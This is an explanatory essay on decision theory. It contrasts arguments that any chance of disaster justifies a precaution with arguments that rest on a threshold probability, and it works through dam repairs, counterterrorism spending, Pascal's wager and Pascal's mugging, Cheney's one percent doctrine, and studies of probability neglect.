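# Arguments from high stakes: ignoring the probability versus acting on an uncertain one

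## The two arguments and the probability at which a precaution is worth its cost

An argument from high stakes is an argument for guarding against a disaster because of how bad it would be. People make such arguments about dams, terrorism, financial crises, climate change and artificial intelligence, usually when nobody can estimate the chance of the disaster precisely. Two different arguments fit this description. One is that the disaster would be so terrible that any chance of it is reason enough to act. The other is that, although nobody knows the exact chance, the evidence indicates that it is high enough to justify the precaution.

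The two arguments sound alike, and a speaker can switch between them within a paragraph. But they go wrong in different ways, and a listener who confuses them may reject a good argument for caution or accept a bad one. Telling them apart takes a little decision theory, the study of how to choose among actions whose results are uncertain.

### Expected value and unresolved probabilities

Probability here means how likely a reasoner should think something is, given the evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers also call this credence. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

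The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* gives the example of a game that costs $1 to play. The player receives $3 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for a net gain of $2 or a net loss of $1. The expected value of playing is therefore (2 × ½) + (−1 × ½), or 50 cents. Not playing is worth zero, so under standard decision theory the player should play. If the prize drops to $2, the expected value of playing is also zero, and either choice is acceptable. Arguments from high stakes depend on the same kind of break-even point, but the uncertain quantity is the probability rather than the prize.

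The probability of a disaster is seldom known as clearly as that of a coin toss. Decision theorists call a choice a "decision under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities and a "decision under uncertainty" when the chooser does not, or knows them too imprecisely. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook devices such as dice and fair coins, and that almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty. An expert's exact figure does not remove the uncertainty for everyone else, because experts have been wrong before and a sensible listener allows for the possibility that they are wrong again.

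Uncertainty about a probability is a matter of degree. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) adds a middle case, "bounded uncertainty", to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. For example, an analyst might know only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 10%. A range of 1.99% to 2% would be practically a known probability, while a range of 1% to 99% would give the analyst almost no information. A probability is unresolved when the evidence confines it to a range or leaves it in dispute.

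### The threshold probability

A chooser can often do without the single figure. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody takes the precaution, L the loss if the harm occurs, C the cost of the precaution, and r the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the chooser pays C for certain and still faces what remains of the risk, so the expected total is C + (1 − r)pL. The precaution is the better option when

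C + (1 − r)pL < pL.

Taking (1 − r)pL from both sides leaves C < rpL, and dividing by rL gives

p > C/(rL).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of the harm at which the precaution is worth its cost.

Suppose repairing a dam costs $2 million, a failure would cost $1 billion, and the repair halves the risk of failure. The threshold is $2 million divided by $500 million, or 0.4%. Now suppose the engineers disagree, and their estimates of the probability of failure range from 1% to 10%.

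| Probability of failure | Expected loss the repair removes | Gain after paying for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | $48 million |
| 1% | $5 million | $3 million |
| 0.4% | $2 million | zero |
| 0.1% | $500,000 | −$1.5 million |

The engineers' estimates differ by a factor of ten, but both are above 0.4%, so the engineers agree on the repair. The difference might matter for other purposes, such as what an insurer should charge, but it doesn't affect this choice.

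C and L must be in the same unit, which is awkward when part of the loss is human life. Sunstein (2014) explains in *The Limits of Quantification* that American regulators start from evidence of what people pay to avoid small risks. If people will pay at most $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the implied "value of a statistical life" is $9 million. At that rate, a hundred deaths in a flood would account for $900 million of the $1 billion loss in the dam example. Critics deny that such prices make sense or are moral, and anyone who agrees with them will dispute L and therefore the threshold.

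It is also easy to compare a probability with the wrong threshold. The product rp is the probability that the precaution makes a difference, not the probability of the disaster itself. In an example from Sunstein's article, a financial crisis would cost $1 trillion and a rule against it would cost $5 billion. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that the rule is worth its cost only if it has at least a 1 in 200 chance of *averting* a crisis. If the rule would stop only half of crises, the probability of a crisis must be at least 1 in 100. Comparing the forecast probability of a crisis with 1 in 200 would then make the rule look twice as good as it is.

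The formula needs r only if the precaution must be paid for even when it does not work. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* models weather warnings that people act on only some of the time, at a rate q. The expected cost is pL without a warning and qC + (1 − q)pL with one. When the two are set equal, q cancels and the threshold is C/L, because people who ignore the warning lose its protection but also save the cost of acting on it. The dam's owner pays $2 million for the repair whether it removes half of the risk or a tenth, so a less effective repair needs a more probable failure to justify it.

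Governments already use this method, which they call breakeven analysis. Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance on regulatory analysis, directs agencies that cannot quantify an important benefit to work out how small that benefit could be before the rule's costs exceeded its benefits. Sunstein gives an example with bounds but no probabilities, in which a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation should go ahead because even the lowest benefit in that range exceeds the cost. Sunstein also says the method fails if nobody can set any bound on the chance of a grave harm, because there is then nothing to compare with the threshold. Decision theorists dispute which rule to use in that case.

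Hansson raises a deeper doubt about expected value itself. The usual defence is that luck evens out over many decisions, so whoever minimises expected deaths will in fact see fewer deaths. That works for seat belts, but luck can't even out in a single decision. In a choice between a 0.1% chance of an accident that kills fifty people and a 10% chance of one that kills one person, the expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, which favours the rarer, larger accident. Hansson sees no compelling reason to follow expected value if this choice is considered alone. He allows that following it may be reasonable as part of a policy covering many decisions. That would justify using expected value for an authority with several hundred dams, but not obviously for nuclear war, a disaster too large for any set of decisions to average out. The doubt doesn't affect the difference between the two arguments, since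 both usually multiply probability by the size of the harm. It does mean that a probability above the threshold is a strong reason to take a precaution but doesn't prove that taking it is the only rational choice.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

With the threshold in hand, each argument can take a definite form. The stakes-only argument runs:

1. The disaster would cause a loss L, and L is enormous.
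2. The probability of the disaster is above zero.
3. L is so large that the precaution is worth its cost at any probability above zero.
4. Therefore, people should take the precaution.

The threshold argument runs:

1. The disaster would cause a loss L, and the precaution would cost C and remove a fraction r of the risk.
2. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster exceeds C/(rL).
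3. The probability is unresolved, but every value that the evidence leaves credible exceeds C/(rL).
4. Therefore, people should take the precaution.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. The problem with the stakes-only argument is its claim that L is large enough to justify the precaution at any probability above zero. This seems plausible because it resembles a true claim, that for any given probability above zero, some loss is large enough, namely any L greater than C/(rp). But that claim lets the loss vary with the probability, while the loss from a real disaster is fixed. The stakes-only argument requires a single loss that is large enough for every probability above zero, and no finite loss is. If the cost of the dam's failure rose from a billion dollars to a quadrillion, far beyond anything a dam could do, the threshold for the $2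 million repair would fall to 4 in a billion, and the repair would still not be worth its cost at probabilities below that.

An arguer can make any chance at all enough to justify acting by making the possible loss or gain infinite, as in Pascal's wager on the existence of God, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinite. The arguer can also raise the stakes each time somebody lowers the probability, as the swindler does in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging. Without such a device, "any chance at all" is an exaggeration of "a very small chance", which evidence can support or undermine.

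In the threshold argument, L is fixed from the start, and the conclusion depends mainly on the claim about the evidence. Suppose a survey finds that the dam stands on sounder rock than anyone had thought. The finding is directly relevant to the threshold argument because it may bring the credible range below 0.4%. It doesn't affect the stakes-only argument unless it shows that the dam *cannot* fail, which no survey will do.

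High stakes matter in both arguments, which is the main reason people confuse them. A larger L lowers the threshold, so someone who is reasoning correctly by threshold may say that even a small chance would justify the cost. In a stylised case that Sunstein describes, an aviation security agency wants scanners that cost $900 million. It cannot quantify the benefits, but it concludes that the scanners are worth buying even if the chance of averting a terrorist attack is very small, because a single attack can cost far more than the scanners.

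The probability needed to justify the scanners depends on which attack the agency has in mind. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, put the total losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001 at about $200 billion, those from the London bombings of 2005 at up to $5 billion, and those from the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 at around $500 million. To be worth their cost, the scanners would need a 0.45% chance of averting an attack on the scale of September 11, or an 18% chance of averting one on the scale of London. No probability would be enough for an attack like Boston, because the attack would cost less than the scanners. The agency in Sunstein's example offers some rough numbers. It has a threshold argument if those numbers are a reason to think that the scanners have at least a 0.45% chance of stopping a second September 11, and a stakes-only argument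 if they concern only how terrible such an attack would be.

### A test for telling them apart

Speakers rarely state their premises explicitly, so a listener needs a way to tell which of the two arguments they are making. A simple test is to suppose the probability were a thousand times lower, with everything else unchanged, and ask whether their advice would change.

In the dam example, the cut lowers the engineers' probability range from 1%–10% to 0.001%–0.01%. The repair would then cost $2 million and reduce the expected loss by only $5,000 to $50,000. An engineer who was reasoning by threshold would withdraw the recommendation. One who still insists on the repair because a billion-dollar flood is unthinkable was never relying on the probability. Neither was one who responds to the lower probability by deciding that the flood would cause far more than $1 billion in losses, since the test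 only works if L is held fixed.

The test can mislead when the precaution is very cheap. If a $100 bolt would halve the risk to the same dam, the threshold is 1 in 5 million. Cutting a 1% chance of failure a thousandfold leaves 1 in 100,000, which is still above the threshold, so an engineer who continues to recommend the bolt is not ignoring the probability. A second thousandfold cut brings the chance to 1 in 100 million, and the bolt is no longer worth fitting. When the advice survives the first cut, the listener should therefore ask at what probability it would change. Someone arguing from a threshold can give at least a rough figure, but someone relying on the stakes alone cannot.

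Circular A-4 recommends that regulators do much the same and look for "switch points", the values of an input at which the net benefits change sign. The probability is only one such input. If the dam repair removed 5% of the risk instead of half, the threshold would rise from 0.4% to 4%. That is in the middle of the engineers' range, so their disagreement would then affect whether the repair was worth its cost.

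Institutions can fail the test as well as people. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) describe a scoring scheme that the US Department of Homeland Security has often used to decide which targets to protect. The scheme added a score of up to 80 for a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack to a score of up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. Cutting the likelihood a thousandfold could therefore lower a target's total by at most 20 points. Mueller and Stewart point out that a vulnerable and important target would get protection even if the likelihood of an attack were zero. Even the stakes-only argument requires some chance of disaster. If the scheme had multiplied the two scores, a target with no chance of being attacked would have scored zero.

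### When a threshold argument fails

Passing the test shows only what kind of argument someone has. A threshold argument can be valid and still fail if its claim about the evidence is false. For example, the engineers' lower bound of 1% might come from old records of dams built to a different design. If a proper inspection put the probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, the argument for the $2 million repair would fail.

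Mueller and Stewart apply the formula above to American counterterrorism. They estimate that annual domestic spending rose by $75 billion after September 11, and assume that the increase removes half of the risk, on top of the 45% that older measures and public vigilance already remove. Dividing the cost by the risk reduction and the loss gives a number of attacks per year, which can exceed one. For the spending to be worth its cost, the United States would have to face, without any protection, 300 attacks a year like the Boston bombing, 30 like London, or three September 11s every four years.

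Mueller and Stewart compare the required number of attacks with the record. In the twelve years after September 11, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States, killing 19 people in total. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the required number is implausibly high and that the increase was not worth its cost. They also find that some security measures, such as hardened cockpit doors, appear to be worth the money.

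The obvious objection is that the record comes from a country with the protection in place, while the threshold concerns a country without it. Mueller and Stewart grant that more plots would have succeeded without the spending, but they answer that many of the plots were small, that the grander ones were well beyond the plotters' abilities, and that few could have caused anything like $500 million of damage. That answer is convincing for conventional attacks, because 54 cases in twelve years is so far below 300 Boston-sized attacks in one year.

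The argument is weaker for the largest disaster Mueller and Stewart consider, a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station in New York, with losses of $5 trillion. Even with losses this large, the spending is worth its cost only if such a bomb would otherwise go off at least about once every 33 years. Twelve years without one is poor evidence against that rate, because a country with no protection at all would still have about a seven in ten chance of getting through those years unharmed. Mueller and Stewart judge the likelihood to be very small, and they may well be right, but the judgement has to rest on how hard it is for terrorists to obtain and detonate such a weapon, because the number of past attacks can add little evidence.

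## Arguments in which any chance is enough

### Pascal's wager

The best-known stakes-only argument is about religion. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician and philosopher, thought that reason could not settle whether God exists. He argued that people should still believe in God, or at least take steps towards belief, because it is their best bet. The argument takes up a few pages of the *Pensées*, his unfinished collection of notes.

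Pascal first treats God's existence like a coin toss, with a probability of one half. If a person stakes one life by wagering for God, a prize of two lives makes the wager an even bet, and anyone who turned down a prize of three would be foolish. Up to this point Pascal has a threshold argument, and a reader who put the probability of God at 1 in 1,000 could fairly answer that three lives are not enough. But Pascal's prize is an eternity of happy life, and when the prize is infinite, any probability above zero is enough.

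The philosopher Alan Hájek reconstructs the finished argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He starts from a table of utilities, which are numbers that represent how much a person values each result:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

The symbols f1, f2 and f3 stand for finite numbers, and their exact size makes no difference. Hájek adds two more premises. A rational person gives God's existence a probability p above zero, and a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility (expected value measured in these units). The expected utility of wagering for God is then

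(∞ × p) + f1 × (1 − p) = ∞,

while the expected utility of wagering against God is

(f2 × p) + f3 × (1 − p),

which is finite. A rational person therefore wagers for God.

This calculation gives the same result for any p above zero. Suppose someone thinks God's existence is 50% likely, then reads about the problem of evil and lowers the figure to one in a million, and later to one in a trillion. Wagering for God has infinite expected utility at every stage, so the reading doesn't change what the person should do. In the threshold formula, the loss L is infinite, and a finite cost divided by an infinite loss gives a threshold of zero. Evidence can change the decision only by lowering the probability to zero, which it hardly ever does.

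Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, show how odd this is by imagining a dial that controls the chance of salvation. Someone choosing between $1 and a gamble on salvation prefers the gamble at every setting above zero, then switches to the dollar at zero. Classical versions of decision theory have an axiom, called continuity, that forbids such jumps. Anyone who defends the wager therefore needs a decision theory that departs from the classical one, and has to say how it differs.

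### Rival gods, and probabilities of zero

Some critics reject the infinity in the table, either because they doubt that infinite utility makes sense or because they suspect that a human being could enjoy an infinite reward only to a finite degree. The more famous complaint is that the table has too few columns. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason in the same way. J. L. Mackie later added that the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Kali or Odin might turn out to be the only people saved. James Cargile showed how easily one can invent more candidates by imagining, for every real number x, a god who likes contemplating x above all else. If each of these gods has some probability above zero and offers an infinite reward, then wagering for any of them has infinite expected utility, and the calculation no longer favours Pascal's God.

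Defenders usually answer that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger proposes that when several options have infinite expected utility, a person should choose the one most likely to deliver the prize. He and William Lycan argue that Pascal's God is the most probable because the idea of an absolutely perfect being is simple, while Cargile's gods leave many questions about their nature open. James Franklin says Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka replies that those Parisians knew about Judaism, Islam, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have thought of other religions.

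Schlesinger's rule is sensible and may rescue Pascal's conclusion. But a person who follows it has to compare the evidence for different religions, which the infinite prize was supposed to make unnecessary. Pascal had also said that reason could decide nothing on that subject.

One objection to the premise about probability comes from strict atheists, who give God's existence a probability of exactly zero, perhaps because an all-powerful and perfectly good being seems contradictory to them. Decision theorists normally treat infinity times zero as zero, so the wager gives these atheists no reason to believe. The usual reply is that such certainty is dogmatic. Hájek and Jackson compare it to being certain about Goldbach's conjecture, an unproven claim in arithmetic that is either necessarily true or necessarily false. Mathematicians without a proof shouldn't give the conjecture a probability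 of 0 or 1, and the existence of God is hardly clearer.

A more cautious unbeliever might give a range for the probability that God exists, such as 0 to 10%, instead of a single figure. Hájek has argued that this is enough to escape the wager. At every value above zero in that range, wagering for God has infinite expected utility. At zero, wagering for God is worth f1 and wagering against is worth f3. If belief has drawbacks in a godless world, f3 is larger, so the better choice differs across the range and rationality doesn't require wagering for God.

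Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, replies that a range reaching down to zero is itself dogmatic. Under the standard rules for learning from evidence, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so the bottom of the range could never rise. Duncan is not a believer, but he says that a booming voice followed by a proof of Goldbach's conjecture written in the sky would change his mind. He also points out that someone with such a range would refuse to pay a penny for a ticket worth $100 million if God exists. This seems right, but if an unbeliever accepts it and raises the bottom of the range slightly above zero, the infinite prize again outweighs everything else.

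Duncan also considers a finite punishment for unbelief and a cautious person who judges each option by its worst expected value. The unbeliever's evidence then matters again, because unbelief is permissible only if the highest probability in the person's range is no greater than the harm of false belief divided by the harm of the punishment. If the punishment is a thousand times worse than a life of mistaken piety, that probability must be 1 in 1,000 or less. The ratio has the same form as the threshold probability for a dam or an airport scanner.

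Finally, a person might assign no probability at all to God's existence, not even a vague one. Pascal somewhat supports this view when he compares the question to a coin landing at an infinite distance. Without a probability, there is nothing to multiply by infinity, so the argument from expected utility does not apply. Even a stakes-only argument requires the premise that the outcome has *some* probability.

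### Why the conclusion may not follow

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, goes further and argues that the conclusion fails even if all three premises are true. Someone could toss a fair coin and wager for God if it lands heads and against God if it lands tails. The expected utility of this plan is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is still infinite, so the plan ties with wagering for God outright. So does a plan to wager for God only if a particular ticket wins a lottery with a million entries. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies, because they use chance to choose between the available acts.

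By Pascal's reasoning, even a person who ignores him and goes for a beer has infinite expected utility, because they still have some small probability of ending up a believer, and that probability times infinity is infinite. The same is true of someone who takes up devil worship, since they might fail at it and convert. Every possible act has the same infinite expected utility, so the rule of maximising expected utility gives no reason to prefer any of them. Pascal wanted an argument that would work however small the probability of God's existence, but the arithmetic that makes this possible also works however small the probability of wagering for God.

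One might use Schlesinger's rule again and choose whatever makes salvation most likely. Hájek accepts that this would break the tie, but the rule is an extra premise, and Pascal's own argument remains invalid without it. Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers respond that the arithmetic must be wrong, since anyone choosing between a 90% and a 10% chance of an infinite reward would rightly prefer the 90%. In some number systems, infinite quantities do shrink when multiplied by a fraction, but they also grow when something is added to them, so salvation would no longer be the best thing possible, as Pascal believed it was. Jackson and Rogers would give up that belief rather than the preference for 90%, and their choice is easy to accept as decision theory.

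Bradley Monton defends Pascal by arguing that someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God, and gets tails, is back in the original situation and has the same reason to toss again. A fair coin tossed repeatedly will sooner or later land heads. Robertson answers with a plan in which someone rolls a four-sided die, then a nine-sided die, then a sixteen-sided die and so on, wagering for God only when a chosen number comes up. The chance of rolling that number falls so quickly that the person has only a one in two chance of ever wagering, even after infinitely many rolls.

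Hájek draws a further consequence, which he calls "Pascal's Revenge". A sceptic might give the premises of the wager only a one in a trillion chance of being true. If they are true, every act has infinite expected utility, and one trillionth of infinity is infinite, so every act has infinite expected utility for the sceptic too. Merely doubting the premises doesn't avoid this result. The sceptic has to keep infinite values out of the calculation or change how it handles them.

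The wager can survive without them. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal was addressing a finite number of people, so a large enough finite reward will persuade even the one who gives God the lowest probability. If that person says one in a billion and wagering means giving up one unit of happiness, then any reward well over a billion units is enough. This version is valid and needs only ordinary arithmetic. But it wouldn't persuade a new doubter who says one in a trillion unless the reward were a thousand times larger, and how good heaven would be doesn't depend on who doubts it. Michael Rota more modestly recommends wagering on Christianity to people who think it at least 50% likely to be true. This is a threshold argument, so it depends on whether the evidence supports 50%.

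### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment *Pascal's Mugging*, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he isn't paid. The arrows are mathematical shorthand for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, about 7.6 trillion layers high. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

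The number 3^^^^3 is finite, but so large that no ordinary doubt can offset it. Yudkowsky suggests writing a decimal point, then as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still leaves, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3. He was worried about an AI that assigned probabilities by Solomonoff induction, a formal rule under which a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. A few symbols can describe a gigantic number of victims, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

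The objection that there could be rival gods is weaker here than it was against Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven, and when every reward is infinite, one can say that the possibilities cancel out. Finite quantities cancel only if they are exactly equal. If paying the stranger is even slightly more likely to save the 3^^^^3 people than to doom them, the difference outweighs everything else in the calculation. Yudkowsky left the problem open, but said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than conclude that anyone should pay.

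Bostrom (2009) retells the story as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*, with numbers small enough to follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at about 1 in 1,000, so he would be giving up 10 livres for an expected return of a tenth of a livre. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, which would be a bargain at the same odds. Pascal replies that this promise is much less believable than the first, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

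The mugger therefore changes currency. He says he is an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives this claim a probability of one in a quadrillion, and puts the chance that the mugger has the powers *and* will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would exactly break even, since

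(10 quadrillion) × (1 in 10 quadrillion) = 1 day.

The mugger now offers 1,000 quadrillion days of life. Pascal puts the chance of receiving them at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is 100 days. His wallet is worth one day to him, which leaves a surplus of 99, and he hands it over. He had doubted the wager because it involves infinities, and the mugger can truthfully tell him that this deal involves none.

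The final offer alone fits the formula for a threshold argument. Pascal stands to lose 1 day and gain 1,000 quadrillion days, so the threshold is 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, and his stated probability is a hundred times higher. If he lowered it a thousandfold, his expected gain would be only a tenth of a day, and he should keep the wallet. The mugger would then promise a thousand times as many days. However sceptical Pascal becomes, the mugger can promise enough to make up for it, because he chooses the stakes after hearing the probability.

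On the most natural reading, Pascal's mistake is to keep the probability fixed as the promise grows, which he didn't do with the 20,000 livres. If he had also treated a promise of a thousand times more happiness as at least a thousand times less believable, the mugger would have gained nothing by raising the offer. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason for lowering the probability in this way in Yudkowsky's version, and the LessWrong forum's entry on the problem summarises it. At most one person in 3^^^^3 can control the fate of that many others, so the probability of being that person should be correspondingly tiny. Hanson's proposal is one of a wider family of methods for distrusting spectacular estimates.

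Hájek and Jackson also mention the reply that for every mugger who rewards payment there could be one who rewards refusal. They point out that Pascal's problem arises even without a mugger. Any stranger in a crowd might secretly be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, so by the same reasoning Pascal should give strangers his wallet unasked. These are bare possibilities, outcomes that nobody has ruled out but that no specific evidence supports, and there are as many against handing over the wallet as for it. Yudkowsky would answer that they might not balance exactly. That is true, but Pascal has no evidence about which way the imbalance goes, and the mugger's word is poor evidence because he profits from lying.

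Other philosophers say Pascal may treat such a small probability as zero, but this policy has serious difficulties of its own. Others accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good that is certain.

In popular use, the name has spread to cases that have little in common with the thought experiment. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 essay on the mugging, criticizes people for applying it to any argument with low probabilities and huge stakes, a standard that would include the argument for buying fire insurance. The label fits when the only support for the probability is that nobody can rule the outcome out, or when the person making the argument answers every doubt by raising the stakes.

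### A mugging with plausible stakes

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the mugging without the Seventh Dimension. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity, and that the brewery also makes vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant puts the probability of the plague at one in a billion and, if the plague is real, the probability that his pint would make the difference at one in a million. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion.

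The stakes come from published work on the long-term future. Earth should stay habitable for around a billion years, and if it supported a billion people at a time, some 10 quadrillion people could live on it. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving those lives has an expected benefit of ten lives, for the price of a drink. Pascal objects that humanity might survive this plague and die out later anyway. He puts the chance of that at 99%, which cuts the expected benefit to a tenth of a life. A life has about 20,000 days, so that is still 2,000 days (the dialogue mistakenly says 200), and Pascal buys the pint.

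Balfour's stranger can't inflate the stakes at will, since they depend on astronomy and population figures that Pascal can check. This makes the argument harder to dismiss than Bostrom's version. Its weak point is the probability. Pascal made up "one in a billion" and "one in a million" on the spot because the stranger pressed him for figures, and he knows nothing that would show that one in a quadrillion is closer to the truth than one in a septillion. The second probability is a billion times smaller, and using it would cut the expected benefit from a tenth of a life to a ten-billionth of one, which is less than a second of life.

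The probability that matters is also the net probability of making a difference, since the £2 might pay for the vaccine or for the electricity that lets an infected sample escape. Pascal needs a reason to think that buying the pint does more to protect humanity than not buying it, and his only evidence is a story told by a man who wants him to buy it. As a threshold argument, the mugging fails at the premise about evidence, because the credible values of the net probability extend far below the threshold and include negative ones.

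The stranger anticipates this and uses it against Pascal, telling him that every choice he makes from now on could affect the survival of humanity. Driving to one shop takes him past an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is on the way to sign a peace treaty. Pascal invents an equally far-fetched story about the other shop, whose orange packaging might make some future leader more aggressive, and suggests treating the two risks as equal. The stranger answers that they are very unlikely to be *precisely* equal, and that with quadrillions of lives at stake, even the smallest difference determines which shop Pascal should choose.

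The stranger's logic is hard to fault if Pascal must maximise expected value and has an exact probability for everything, but the conclusion is useless as advice. Pascal would spend his life trying to detect differences that no evidence could reveal, and an hour's thought about the shops would leave him no better informed. Someone deciding whether to fund disease surveillance has an equally large future at stake, but can draw on records of past outbreaks and known ways in which surveillance limits them.

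### The one percent doctrine

Governments and their critics have made arguments of this kind too. Hájek and Jackson cite the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who argued in 1985 that a worldwide nuclear war has negative infinite utility. They also cite people who wanted to ban DNA research because it might create a bacterium that would kill everyone. Derek Leben has similarly compared the risks of AI research to Pascal's wager. Hájek's objection to the wager applies to all these arguments. If nuclear war is infinitely bad, every policy that leaves any chance of it has an expected utility of minus infinity, and both disarmament and deterrence leave some chance. A ban on DNA research might also end in extinction, if it prevented a cure for a natural plague. Treating a loss as infinite therefore doesn't help us choose between policies.

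The best-known example from government is in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), in which the journalist Ron Suskind describes a November 2001 briefing about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. By Suskind's account, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond.

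A 1% chance of a nuclear attack would be an excellent reason to act. Mueller and Stewart assumed that a nuclear bomb in New York would cause a loss of $5 trillion. One per cent of that is $50 billion, so a precaution that removed the whole risk would be worth up to $50 billion, which would pay for a great deal of intelligence work and better security at nuclear sites. Treating the attack as certain raises the limit to $5 trillion. A $1 trillion war to remove the threat would then seem cheap, although it would cost twenty times the expected loss. Cheney could have made a good threshold argument for a vigorous response, but by treating the threat "as a certainty" he made a bad argument that could be used to support almost any response.

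From 1% upwards, the doctrine makes the evidence irrelevant. An intelligence officer's job includes finding out how likely a threat is, but the policy would be the same whether the officer found a chance of 60% or 2%. The doctrine still isn't a pure stakes-only argument, because it leaves open what to do about a chance of one in a million.

The doctrine also has its own version of the problem of rival gods. An attack on a nuclear-armed country might have a 1% chance of bringing down its government and scattering its weapons. Treating that outcome as certain would require officials to refrain from the attack, while treating the possible help to al-Qaeda as certain would require them to attack. Comparing the two chances would settle the matter, but the doctrine rules that out. Strong forms of the precautionary principle, the family of rules for guarding against unproven harms, run into a similar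 difficulty.

### Experiments on probability neglect

Psychologists have some evidence about why such reasoning appeals to people. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect. His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, published in 2001.

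Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people to imagine a study that carried some risk of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid that risk. The outcome was either a $20 penalty or a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and its probability varied between participants. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so a 99-fold increase in risk raised the amount by less than half. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about 10 cents, and the median participant would pay about seventy times that.

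Part of the gap may arise because a shock has no set price. Anyone can work out that 1% of a $20 penalty is 20 cents, but people who have no number to multiply may pick a modest sum whatever the odds. The experiment alone can't separate this effect from the effect of fear.

*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports a study that avoids the problem by describing the same harm in two ways. Law students at Chicago and Harvard each stated the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Half the groups read only that the risk was of cancer. The others also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs.

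| Description | Risk | Chicago median | Harvard median | Harvard mean | Harvard students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $241 | 20 |
| Plain | 1 in 1,000,000 | $25 | $25 | $59 | 19 |
| Vivid | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $250 | 13 |
| Vivid | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 | $200 | $211 | 15 |

With the plain description, making the risk ten times smaller cut the median payment to a quarter. With the vivid description, people at Chicago would pay as much to remove the smaller risk as the larger one, and people at Harvard would pay more, though that increase was far from statistically significant. Paying $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 implies a value of $10 million per statistical life, close to the $9 million in Sunstein's example. The Harvard students who would pay $200 to remove a 1 in a million risk of a gruesome cancer were implicitly valuing a life at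 $200 million.

The groups were very small. Sunstein and Zeckhauser say that the Chicago sample did not permit firm conclusions, and the Harvard groups of 13 and 15 were too small to show that probability had *no* effect. The answer sheet also limited students to $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 and above, so nobody could offer $10 for the smaller risk, the proportionate amount for someone who would pay $100 for the larger one. The lack of smaller amounts may explain why payments fell only to a quarter with the plain description. It can't explain the result with the vivid description, where students could have ticked $25 and mostly didn't.

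Sunstein and Zeckhauser later ran their own version of the shock experiment. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011) reports that the price people would accept was the same for a 1% chance of a shock as for a 100% chance. This repeats the original result, although the researchers had already argued for the effect.

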